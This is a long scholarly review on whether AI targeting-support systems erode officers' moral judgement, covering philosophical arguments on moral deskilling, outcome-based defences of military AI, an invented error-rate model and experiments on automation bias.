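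Dougherty shows that Ryle changed his mind more than once about whether virtue is a kind of knowledge. In a 1945 lecture he held that virtue was a kind of know-how, which explained why nobody can learn it from lectures. By 1949 he was calling "moral knowledge" a strained phrase. In a 1958 essay he accepted moral knowledge again, but as neither information nor technique. In his last paper on the subject, in 1972, he decided that someone who learns to be honourable becomes a certain kind of person, and only derivatively comes to know something.

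Annas and, more recently, Matt Stichter have revived the idea that virtue is a skill. Dougherty thinks such proposals still face Ryle's difficulty that virtue, unlike a practical skill, seems to require commitment. A person can be very good at chess and bored by it. Defenders could treat commitment as a skill itself, but Dougherty says they have yet to consider this.

The dispute has limited bearing on moral deskilling, because moral skill could fade on either view. If Annas and Stichter are right, virtue as a whole might fade. On Ryle's later view, only the know-how can, but know-how is all that Vallor means by moral skill. In 1972 Ryle still held that people forget skills, but he denied that they forget "keennesses", his word for the things they care about.

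An officer who has kept his moral commitment but lost his know-how will want retraining once somebody shows him what he missed, while an officer who has lost both may not see why he needs it.

### Hugh Thompson at My Lai

Hovd, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, accepts that people acquire virtue through habit but denies that soldiers have to acquire theirs in war. In his view, Vallor's argument works only if military virtue shares nothing with ordinary virtue. If military courage is simply courage exercised by a soldier, a moderately decent recruit already has most of what is needed to judge well and only has to learn what is going on in unfamiliar surroundings.

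Hovd has two reasons for thinking that soldiers' moral character can't be a separate kind of character. First, most modern soldiers see so little combat that they could hardly form a habit there, even counting the time they spend reflecting on their duties, so military training has to build on character they already have. Second, if only people with experience of war could judge how soldiers behave in it, civilians would have no standard by which to oversee an army. Hovd asks how the US Congress would then be any better placed to oversee soldiers than the unqualified supervisors Vallor describes are to oversee autonomous weapons.

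His main example is Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, whom Vallor herself admires. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in My Lai and My Khe, two hamlets of the Vietnamese village of Son My. The army had believed the village was a Viet Cong stronghold, but the soldiers met no resistance. Thompson and his crew were flying an observation helicopter in support of the operation. When he realised what was happening, he tried everything he could to stop the killing, and at one point landed the helicopter between the advancing troops and the civilians running from them.

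Hovd draws on a biography by Trent Angers to look for the source of this in Thompson's childhood. Thompson's family valued discipline and integrity, and denounced racism in segregated Georgia. He was a boy scout and active in the Episcopal church. Hovd then asks whether it is really impossible to imagine such a man supervising autonomous weapons well, even though he would have learned little of his morality from war.

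Thompson's case seriously weakens Vallor's 2015 claim that soldiers can learn military virtue only in war, because the men doing the killing were in the same war. But a biography of one hero can't show which part of his life made the difference. Hovd doesn't compare Thompson with the soldiers on the ground, some of whom presumably also had churchgoing parents.

Thompson's situation also differed from that of an officer at a screen. He saw the massacre himself. Once he understood what was happening, recognizing that it was wrong took no special training. He needed the courage to confront armed men from his own side, which a good upbringing may well supply. It is much less clear how that upbringing would have helped him if the same villagers had been presented to him as a list of suspected Viet Cong, each with a score.

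Vallor can also give up the view that Hovd attributes to her. She writes in her 2013 paper that military virtue keeps soldiers "morally continuous with society", which suggests that it has something in common with civilian virtue. She adds that compassion and courage look very different in battle than in civic life. Together these claims suggest a middle position, that ordinary character carries over to a new setting but a newcomer still has a lot to learn that can be learned only there. For example, a kind person who starts work on a cancer ward is kind from the first morning but may still spend months saying the wrong things to dying patients.

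On this view, civilian oversight makes sense again. Members of Congress can call witnesses, compare a year of strikes and take months to reach a judgment. They don't have to decide from a single file whether to kill a particular man that night, just as hospital trustees don't have to perform surgery. Hovd's point about the rarity of combat also applies poorly to targeting staff, because Lavender's users reviewed dozens of people a day, often enough to form a habit, possibly a bad one.

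### When the institution loses the skill

Hovd thinks moral deskilling can happen to a profession, but not to the character of its members. He returns to Braverman, who cared less about whether a factory as a whole had lost any ability than about how control had passed from workers to managers. Hovd argues that in a profession such as medicine or soldiering, by contrast, the most important question is whether the institution still serves the common good it exists for. He sees little wrong with moving ethical knowledge from professionals into procedures or the design of technology, as long as the institution as a whole does not lose it.

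He builds this account on the idea that skills depend on surroundings. A decent trumpeter at sea level will play worse in thin mountain air. The National Basketball Association widened the lane in front of the basket from 6 feet to 12 in 1951 and to 16 in 1964, which curbed tall stars such as George Mikan and Wilt Chamberlain. Neither man had become a worse athlete, but their skills now counted for less. A champion cross-country skier of the 1970s would struggle in a race today because modern skis and wax favour more muscular bodies.

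A soldier's surroundings are mostly an institution, which Hovd defines as an organisation of people in different roles who share an end and follow formal rules and informal norms. He borrows from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of its owner's memory. Later philosophers extended the idea to law. A judge uses statutes, precedents and court procedure to reach a verdict, and could not do the same thinking without them. Hovd suggests that an army is a tool of this sort, which lets soldiers deliberate and act for the safety of a whole country when none of them could secure it alone. Following Aquinas, he holds that commanders and subordinates need different kinds of practical wisdom, and that good obedience is never blind.

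If a technology changes the institution, people with the same character may no longer be equipped to act well in it. Hovd worries most about scale, because autonomous weapons let an army multiply its attacks without finding more people. Drones had already made air power much cheaper. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, defended drone strikes on the ground that the technology was not unlawful in itself and that the United States had bombed enemy leaders since the Second World War. Hovd objects that considering the technology in itself leaves out how often a state uses it and what life is like for people who have armed aircraft circling over them day after day.

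Hovd's account is easy to apply to a targeting cell, though he does not discuss one. In a hypothetical cell that works through five files a week, the analyst who built a file sits across the room from the lawyer who reviews it, and mentions that the second informant has a grudge. The commander remembers that the last three strikes were all in the same district. If the same people are then given software that proposes two hundred targets a day, the analyst no longer knows where the files are weak, so the lawyer hears nothing about informants. The lawyer still asks whether the harm expected from each strike would be excessive, but it is nobody's job to ask what two hundred strikes will do to the district. Damage reports go to another office, and whoever set the software's threshold never reads them. The cell now judges worse, even though every member could still pass the ethics examination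 they passed a year ago.

Hovd's account and Vallor's predict different results if the staff return to five files a week. If Hovd is right, they should judge well again almost immediately. If they have lost moral skill, they should struggle even at the old pace. Disengaged officers would also recover at the old pace, but they could recover inside the fast cell too if someone gave them a reason to try harder. The officers Hovd describes could not, because none of them can see enough of what the cell is doing.

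The account has gaps. Koh was defending a government's policy, and officials may have fully understood what drones did to the people underneath and accepted it. Knowingly doing harm on a larger scale is a moral failure, but it doesn't show that anyone's capacity for judgement had declined. Hovd also admits that philosophers need to do more work before they can say whether the idea of an extended mind suits military ethics.

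The institution also needs skilled individuals. If obedience is never blind, subordinates must be able to tell when an order does not serve the common good. And if an army builds its ethical knowledge into software, somebody has to put it there. Vallor considers whether armies might cultivate moral skill in their programmers instead of their soldiers, and asks what practice would give the programmers that skill. Hovd has no answer to that, but he thinks deskilling is more likely among military leaders than among ordinary operators, because leaders are responsible for the whole. In the case of Lavender, that would shift attention from B. to whoever lowered the threshold.

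### Doubts about the concept

*Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, published in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, accepts that the question of moral deskilling is critically important but argues that deskilling may be an inadequate or even inappropriate concept for analysing it. It also argues that writers on the subject confuse matters by treating "the warrior" and "the soldier" as the same figure, and that their picture of autonomous weapons is highly speculative.

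The charge of speculation was fair against writing about imagined swarms of robots under a single supervisor. It is weaker against worries about decision-support systems, which armies already use in war, although the effect of these systems on their users is still speculative.

A warrior is commonly distinguished from a soldier as someone who fights in person and lives by a code of honour, while a soldier does a job within a disciplined organisation. An officer who reviews proposed targets is barely a warrior in this sense. The officer needs patience, a willingness to say "I don't know" to a superior, and the ability to stay attentive through the fortieth file of the day, qualities one would also look for in an auditor or a magistrate. Testing such officers for physical courage might therefore show a great decline without showing how well they approve targets.

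Deskilling assumes that people once had a skill and that the skill had a recognisable standard, as with a machinist who loses a craft to a machine. Neither is obvious here. Nobody used to build files on junior militants, so officers may never have had the skill of judging such cases, and experienced officers often disagree about which strikes are proportionate. Without an agreed standard, a researcher can show that officers judge differently after five years with the software but cannot easily show that they judge worse. Some failures do have a standard, though, because whether the man on the list had given his phone to his son is a question of fact.

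The term "deskilling" can also hide a change of mechanism. Güneysu predicts that autonomous weapons will first cause "a slacking-off" among military personnel and then, over a longer period, a loss of military ethics. Slacking off is disengagement, and calling both stages "deskilling" doesn't explain how the first leads to the second. Güneysu's description of the end state is more helpful, with military virtues surviving only minimally and with little substance. Officers might, for example, speak sincerely of honour and restraint without knowing how to apply either to the next file.

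### Whether practice in killing makes people better at judging it

Unlike practising the lyre, killing people or deciding to kill them may harm the person who does it, which complicates the argument for more practice.

Psychologists use the term *moral injury* for the lasting distress of people who have done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates their deepest moral convictions. In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar treat it as a form of character deterioration, which just societies are morally committed to preventing. Autonomous weapons could in principle reduce the risk by relieving soldiers of the burden of killing. Cappuccio and colleagues ask whether these weapons would do this better than similar remedies, and whether armies ought to use them for this purpose. They present moral injury and moral deskilling as opposite dangers, because killing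 may damage a soldier, but a soldier whom a machine spares from killing may never develop military virtue. They conclude that this creates problematic trade-offs.

Aristotle gives this worry some support. If pain can destroy a person's judgement about what to do, an officer who has spent years choosing whom to kill might end up a worse judge than a newcomer. B. worried about something similar in grieving soldiers.

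Officers can practise judgement without killing anyone. An officer does so by investigating a proposed target for an hour and turning it down, or by working through last year's strikes to find out which ones went wrong. Defenders of the deskilling argument can recommend more of this practice without recommending more war, although Vallor doubts that war games and simulators have the "moral gravity" to produce real virtue.

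A decision-support system also probably doesn't spare anyone from moral injury. The officer still authorises the killing that the software proposes, and may see it on video afterwards. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), by a US Navy lieutenant commander, warns that teams of humans and machines may produce new moral injuries instead of protecting people from the old ones. An officer who approves forty strikes in a shift could feel the moral burden of all of them despite having had little practice in judging any.

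Researchers measuring this effect could easily misread low distress, because moral injury requires its victim to notice that something was wrong. If officers who used targeting software were less distressed than their predecessors, the software might have protected them or helped them make better decisions, but they might equally have stopped noticing when something was wrong.

### The narrower claim that remains

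A more modest version of the argument is still plausible, although these objections show that we should not expect officers to forget that murder is wrong, or think that only war can teach them to judge it. To judge a target well, an officer has to know many details, such as how a family moves around a house at night or how an informant talks when he is settling a score. People learn these by working on cases, not from a decent upbringing or a course on the laws of war.

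Officers who have only ever approved finished proposals are the most at risk, since they may never become familiar with such things. Psychologists would have to determine whether experienced officers lose their familiarity, and how quickly, because Aristotle's remark about forgetting doesn't settle this.

The more moral skill resembles reading an instrument or knowing a neighbourhood, the more reasonable it is to look for evidence in other occupations, such as among pilots whose cognitive skills weaken when automation does their work. But the resemblance also makes it harder to maintain, with Vallor, that the skill is precious in itself, because few people would mourn the ability to read thermal images once a machine could do it better. Her defenders can insist that noticing and caring are inseparable, which would make the loss a grave one, but they would then need evidence from outside aviation.

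## The view that better outcomes justify some loss of skill

Some writers on military ethics argue that if machine recommendations lead to fewer wrongful deaths, an army should use them, even if its officers lose some moral skill in judging targets. They treat this loss as most people would treat a loss of skill in reading thermal images. On this view, it would be self-indulgent to keep officers in practice when more civilians would die as a result.

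Some people who worry about the technology accept part of this view. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, mainly warns commanders against hiding behind software. But he adds that a commander who rejects a more precise system for a less discriminating human process is not innocent, because he accepts avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety". Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, takes a similar view in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* She wants humans to remain accountable but thinks AI could improve armies' record on civilian harm.

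### Arkin on fear, anger and revenge

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin predicts that robots will eventually obey the laws of war better than people do, though not perfectly. He argues that a robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot first, and that its designers can leave out anger. It can also combine information from more sources than a person could in the same time, and report crimes by the soldiers it works with.

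Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office as evidence of how people behave in war. About a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. Angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically, and those who had lost a member of their team also committed more violations. Arkin lists the desire for revenge after heavy losses among the likely causes of war crimes.

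Most of this argument concerns people under fire. An officer who reviews proposals at a desk rarely has to choose between his own life and a stranger's. He may still be angry, as B. observed of colleagues who had just lost friends. A targeting system has no emotions, but it applies whatever threshold its users choose, and they may choose it in anger.

One of Arkin's examples fits decision-support systems better. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Arkin partly blames "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, adds that the ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but the operators ignored this and thought it was descending. The passengers might have lived if the crew had trusted the system more.

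Arkin is more cautious than his reputation suggests. He lists getting a machine to tell combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems", and this is most of what a targeting officer needs a machine to do. Arkin (2015) supports a moratorium on autonomous weapons until researchers know whether the weapons can save civilians, and would not oppose a ban if they can't. He also suggests building ethical advisory systems for human soldiers, a kind of decision-support system.

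### Heller's comparative test

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, defends the position most directly. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he calls his argument "unabashedly consequentialist", meaning that he judges weapons by their results. He would let a state use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state showed that the weapon would comply with the law there at least as well as human soldiers would.

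Heller applies the same test to decision-support systems. One critic wrote that such systems hamper their users' autonomy by shaping their choices. Heller answers that if the software helps soldiers identify lawful targets more accurately, it enables them. In his view, automation bias does harm only when the recommendation is wrong. When it is right, the danger is that a person will distrust it. He therefore wants humans in the loop only when we can't trust the machine. But a machine may be right about 960 proposals out of 1,000, and an army employs a reviewer to find the other 40 because nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

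Heller also cites evidence that experience may improve judgement less than defenders of human judgement suppose. In a 1993 test, naval anti-air warfare officers reached different conclusions depending on the order in which they received the evidence. They also neglected the reliability of their sources and tended to remember whatever supported their conclusion. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. If years of practice improve judgement so little, officers have less skill to lose than Vallor fears. However, assessing an approaching aircraft uses only some of the skills an officer needs to weigh the lives of a family.

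Heller's argument works less well against officers who have time. He trusts the people who program and activate a weapon more than he trusts soldiers, because they decide before the battle, when they are rested and can think slowly. An intelligence officer with an hour for each file is in much the same position, but one with twenty seconds is not. Heller's evidence is therefore mainly evidence against hurried review, which defenders of moral skill also dislike.

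The philosopher Erich Riesen counts the effects on soldiers among the outcomes. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA, he argues that a state should spare its troops unnecessary moral and psychological risk as well as the risk of death. He imagines a strike that would kill three terrorists and three civilians. He would rather have a panel of eleven decide on it than one commander, even if both were equally likely to be right, because guilt does less damage when many people share it. Riesen grants that sharing responsibility might make a drone pilot behave worse, but says that it can't affect how an autonomous weapon behaves. A decision-support system still involves a person in the decision, so sharing responsibility might make that person behave worse too.

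### Clear rules in place of virtue

Other writers would tolerate some loss of practical wisdom because they think rules can serve the same purpose. Rebera and Wood (2025) describe and criticise this view in *Virtues and Rules in War*, and find it in earlier work, mostly about drones, by Schulzke and by Renic.

Schulzke argues that an army can fairly give drone pilots more and stricter rules than soldiers under fire, who have no time to interpret complicated rules and have to rely on character. A drone pilot far from the front can usually wait, rest and consult. Rules also make people act more uniformly, and supervisors can check compliance without examining anyone's character. Renic traces how the ideal of the good warrior has shifted from physical courage towards professionalism and obedience to the laws of war. If rules can guide people who fight at little risk, a targeting officer could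 lose a good deal of practical wisdom and still do the job.

Rebera and Wood answer that rules are clear mainly in easy cases, where a good person would also know what to do. Hard cases require interpretation, which takes judgement. A rule that gives a clear answer where a thoughtful person is torn should be suspected for that reason. They also deny that rules make supervision easier. A supervisor who looks only at conduct can compare it with what a virtuous person would do as easily as with a rule, and motives are no easier to discover under a system of rules. Renic's history describes how the ideal changed but doesn't show that the change was for the better.

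They use the case of Ruslan Anitin, a Russian conscript, to show that people can still be merciful when they fight from a distance. Ukrainian drones hunted him through his trenches in 2023 until he came out with his hands up. The crew hesitated, fearing a trick, but took him prisoner after officers had conferred. The pilot later said he had felt sorry for him. The case is weaker evidence against rules than it looks, because the law already forbids killing a soldier who is surrendering, and the difficult judgement was whether he really was.

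A rule can also permit too much. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) warns that machines that strictly follow the law of war could conflict with its humanitarian ethos. Scharre's story of the little girl with the goats is an example.

Rebera and Wood define practical wisdom so that followers of any moral theory need it, and they don't conclude that armies must teach virtue ethics. Because people at screens are safer and have more time, we can expect more of their judgement. They may have to evaluate a proportionality assessment that software has produced, or believe a junior colleague over an algorithm.

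This argument is convincing about hard cases, but it doesn't establish how many of an army's cases are hard. If most proposals concern rocket launchers in open desert, clear rules may be enough for nearly all of them. The army could then send the rest to a few skilled reviewers, though it would still need someone to notice which cases are hard.

### Counting the errors that get through

An invented example shows what the outcome-first argument needs. Suppose that software recommends 1,000 targets and that an officer reviews each one.

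Errors passed = recommendations × machine error rate × (1 − share of errors the reviewer catches)

If 10 per cent of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors approves the other 40. If years of habitual approval halve the catch rate to 30 per cent, the reviewer approves 70. The table also includes cases with a better machine and with one that an enemy has deceived.

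| Machine | Error rate | Errors passed by strong reviewer (catches 60%) | Errors passed by weak reviewer (catches 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 40 | 70 |
| Improved | 4% | 16 | 28 |
| Deceived | 20% | 80 | 140 |

The argument that better outcomes justify some loss of skill is that fewer errors get through with the improved machine and a much weaker reviewer (28 per 1,000 recommendations) than with the original machine and a strong reviewer (40). Because the weaker reviewer misses 70 per cent of the machine's errors, this holds only if the machine's error rate is below about 5.7 per cent (1,000 × 0.057 × 0.7 ≈ 40). At an error rate of 4 per cent, even a reviewer who caught nothing would let through 40 errors, as many as the strong reviewer did with the original machine.

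The best result for an army not facing deception is 16, with the improved machine and the strong reviewer. Someone who cares only about outcomes therefore has a reason to accept a loss of skill only if the army can't have both. Vallor's argument implies that the army can't keep both for long, because the software takes away the practice that maintains skill. Another reason is Heller's point that people accept a machine's decisions less critically as it becomes more reliable. The two rates in the formula are therefore unlikely to change independently.

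A lower error rate can still result in more wrongful deaths if the army considers more targets. If the improved software leads it to consider 5,000 targets instead of 1,000, the weak reviewer passes 140 errors, twice as many as with the original machine.

The formula leaves out lawful targets that the reviewer wrongly rejects. An officer who rejected everything would catch every error, but might spare a rocket crew that kills civilians the next morning. The formula also treats all errors as equal, although one strike may destroy an empty shed and another may kill a wedding party, so 28 errors could be worse than 70. Finally, it requires each recommendation to be classed as right or wrong, which nobody can do when competent people disagree about whether a strike would be proportionate.

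### Skill as insurance

Skilled reviewers are most valuable when the machine performs badly. Replacing a strong reviewer with a weak one lets through 12 more errors with the improved machine, and 60 more when an enemy has deceived the machine. A post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that adversaries can feed military AI inputs designed to make it misclassify targets. A machine can also fail without enemy interference. Filler describes an algorithm trained on data from cities to recognise hostile behaviour, which then flags ordinary life in the countryside as hostile.

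Suppose an army has to choose between the original machine with strong reviewers and the improved machine with weak ones, and that deception would raise either machine's error rate to 20 per cent. Choosing the improved machine results in 12 fewer errors in an ordinary batch of 1,000, but 60 more in a batch where the enemy deceives the machine. It is the better choice if such deception occurs in fewer than one batch in six.

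Someone who judges by outcomes can accept this argument completely, because it is about wrongful deaths. They may still dispute how to guard against those deaths, since a second, independently built system or a small reserve of trained officers might cost less than keeping everyone in practice. The example may also overstate the strong reviewer's advantage. It assumes that this reviewer's catch rate stays at 60 per cent under deception, but a decoy that fools the software may also fool an officer looking at the same image.

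### Who decides how many deaths are too many

In a 2025 policy note for HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey grants that decision-support systems can sometimes help protect civilians, but she fears that they will reduce proportionality to a numerical calculation. Heller agrees that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage will be difficult for machines, but replies that it is difficult for people too, and he sees no reason to think that soldiers do it any better.

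*Unreliable Protection* (2020), by Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, tested how far experts agree. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 members of the American public, and asked how many civilian deaths would be legitimate. The experts did not converge on a number, and the Israeli officers tolerated fewer deaths than the American ones. But unlike the laypeople, the experts and officers were sensitive to relevant factors, so they seem to have known what should count for or against a strike even though they did not agree on how much weight to give it.

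Because the experts don't share a standard, defenders of human judgement can't say that trained officers know the right number, and outcome-first thinkers can't show that a machine does better. In a philosophical follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan doubt that experts can give much practical guidance and suggest approaching proportionality through virtue ethics. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute would look instead at how an army reaches its decision and whether it investigates the harm afterwards.

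Someone who puts outcomes first still has to accept that somebody must make these evaluations, since otherwise nobody could say which deaths were wrongful. That doesn't mean every officer who approves a target must be good at making them. Heller proposes "meaningful human certification", in which people decide beforehand what a system may attack and check that it can do so lawfully. But staff officers can also make bad decisions in advance, as the fixed allowance of civilian deaths in Gaza suggests. The people who certify a system also need practice in judgement.

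### If moral skill is good in itself

Someone who counts only deaths must reject Vallor's claim that moral skill has value in itself. Other consequentialists could count skilled judgement as one of the goods in an outcome and weigh it against the rest. In the invented example, an army that kept the original machine to preserve its officers' skill would approve 12 more wrongful strikes in every thousand, which would be hard to explain to the victims' families. But Vallor doesn't say that the skill is worth those lives, so she could favour the improved machine and still regret the loss of skill.

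Some critics of autonomous weapons don't treat human judgement as a good to be weighed against others. Schwarz and Renic write in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) that machines' lack of any conception of the value of life matters, even if humans are far from ideal. Heller asks why this lack should lead to more violence. The critics' objection doesn't depend on whether it does, because they object to the way the killing is done. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) argues that the case for calling such weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to support a ban. He also concedes, in a passage Heller quotes, that saving noncombatants would establish "a strong consequentialist case" for using the weapons.

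These critics should be satisfied if a person approves each strike, unless that person approves targets the way B. did. Someone who judges by outcomes would object to such approvals only if they led to more wrongful deaths.

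## Whether officers in fact defer to the machine

Approving targets as B. did can erode officers' judgement only if they actually work that way. Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied how far people defer to automated advice, at first in flight simulators and only recently with soldiers, and their results conflict.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it. An officer would be making this error if he approved a strike on a lorry that software had labelled a rocket launcher when the video showed crates of tomatoes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The same officer might overlook an ambulance behind the lorry because the software doesn't mark ambulances.

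French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe two early experiments. In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues tested flight crews in a NASA simulator. Some crews had an electronic checklist that advised them to shut down one engine, although the ordinary instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three-quarters of these crews shut down the engine the checklist named, compared with a quarter of the crews with a paper checklist. Recordings showed that they also discussed much less information before deciding. The study was small, but a later one by Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had a similar result. They told participants that an automated aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. People with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to announce, while people without it noticed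 97 per cent of the same problems.

Nobody in these simulators had time to lose a skill. The people with the aid checked their instruments less, which is disengagement.

Another reason for deferring is moral buffering, an idea that Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, take from a 2006 article by the engineer Mary Cummings. People who follow a machine can share the blame for a terrible outcome with the software or with whoever ordered them to use it. This protects them, often without their realising it, from the guilt they would feel if they had acted on their own judgement. An officer with automation bias believes the software too readily, whereas one engaged in moral buffering may doubt a recommendation and approve it anyway. An experimenter who records only whether people follow the machine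 can't tell these officers apart.

It can be hard to establish whether people deferred to the machine at all. French and Lindsay treat the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner as a case of automation bias. They say the ship's Aegis system misidentified the aircraft as a fighter and none of the eighteen people in the command crew disagreed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the opposite, that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. Heller also blames distrust of the system, but on the narrower ground that the crew ignored its altitude reading. A crew can believe one output and ignore another, but Aegis can't have identified the same aircraft as both a fighter and an airliner. Until that contradiction is resolved, the case is poor evidence for either side.

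### Australian cadets and the man with a camera

Dobos and colleagues tested whether software changes decisions to shoot. Their participants were 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, mostly in their third year. Almost half had taken a university course in military ethics. Each cadet played a gunner who protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission by controlling a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so the cadets could not identify an enemy by a weapon alone. They could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

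Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and clicked a mouse to shoot, or let the clip run out. In one series, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect labels, and some had none. The labels were like those of Athena AI, a program that draws a box around an object and names it. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it followed the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

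Dobos and colleagues fitted four statistical models, one for each series at each of two video resolutions. The labels had no statistically significant effect in any of them. They conclude that the cadets relied on what they saw for themselves, and that both optimists and pessimists about military AI are too quick to assume that people will heed it.

The published coefficients also show how often the cadets decided correctly. In a standard logit model, the probability of a correct decision is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the sum of the coefficients that apply to a clip. For the higher-resolution version of the first series, the intercept is 0.84 and the coefficient for the object is −1.72, which adds 1.72 to x for a rifle and subtracts 1.72 for a camera. With clothing and labels averaged out, x is 2.56 for a rifle and −0.88 for a camera. These values imply that the cadets decided correctly about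 93 per cent of the time when the figure held a rifle and about 29 per cent of the time when he held a camera. Dobos and colleagues don't convert their coefficients into percentages, so these percentages are calculations from their results.

| Clips | Correct when the figure was armed | Correct when the figure was unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| First series (rifle or camera), higher resolution | 93% | 29% |
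| First series, lower resolution | 82% | 14% |
| Second series (gun or phone), higher resolution | 96% | 94% |
| Second series, lower resolution | 98% | 87% |

If the model is right, the cadets shot about seven in ten of the people who came out of the cabin with a camera, even in the clearer footage. Perhaps a raised camera looks like an aimed rifle. Dobos and colleagues don't discuss the figure, and they call the right decision in their scenarios fairly obvious.

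The cadets' unaided judgement was therefore often poor, and a habit of approving recommendations had not caused this. Anyone who believed the correct labels would have spared most of the people with cameras. This supports Heller's point that distrusting a machine can also get people killed. It also complicates research on deskilling, because officers who judge badly after five years with targeting software may have judged just as badly before they used it.

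The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect of the labels. In the clearer footage of the first series, the estimated effect of correct labels, compared with the average over all label conditions, is zero, with a standard error of 0.21. The true effect could plausibly lie about two standard errors either side of that, so in the clips with a camera, correct labels could have raised the share of right decisions from 29 to about 38 per cent, or lowered it to about 22 per cent, without the researchers detecting it. The uncertainty is greater for a direct comparison of correct with incorrect labels. Assuming a balanced design, cadets could have decided correctly in 37 per cent of the camera clips with correct labels and 20 per cent of those with incorrect ones, a difference large enough to matter to an army.

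The standard errors are even larger for blurred footage, where one might expect software to help most. The closest result to an effect was that cadets did somewhat worse on clips with no labels in the lower-resolution version of the first series, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets ignored the labels partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong. That can hardly be the whole explanation, since Skitka's participants received a similar warning and still relied on their aid. The cadets could also see the scene themselves and had only one figure to watch. Each cadet took part in only one session, which is too short to learn that a system is usually right and stop checking it, as B.'s colleagues did.

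A cadet who ignored the label could still look at the man's hands, but if an officer sees only a name and a score and ignores the score, nothing on the screen helps him decide whether the man is a militant.

### When people cannot check the answer

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied people who could not go back to the evidence. Their two experiments had 135 and 423 participants, none recruited for military expertise. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. After hearing a robot's opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The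 robot said that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with participants at random.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. When it agreed, they kept their answer about 98 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, 72 per cent of initial answers were right, but only 54 per cent of final answers were right after the robot disagreed. Participants who had felt sure of their first answer were less likely to change it. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

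Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real military target identification. In one respect, though, the participants were in a similar position to an officer given a score. Once the symbol had disappeared, they had only an uncertain memory to weigh against the machine's assessment.

The largest experiment on the subject shows that some deference of this kind is reasonable. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which they could accept or ignore. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively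 tested or still in testing, and half of the advice was wrong.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The adviser contradicted them only about half the time, so if they hardly ever changed an answer it had confirmed, they gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. However, they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, little better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

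Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how people's knowledge of AI affected whether they switched to the algorithm's answer. The probability of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for people with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

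Horowitz and Kahn's result on ability matters more for moral deskilling. People who got every practice round wrong switched to the algorithm's answer over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for people who got every round right. The most accurate group followed the well-tested algorithm in about 20 per cent of rounds and the unfinished one in about 16 per cent, while the least accurate group followed both about equally. If officers who lose skill also become more deferential, deference and deskilling could reinforce each other. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study compared people who already differed in ability, and its task, identifying a tail fin, takes no moral skill.

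### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

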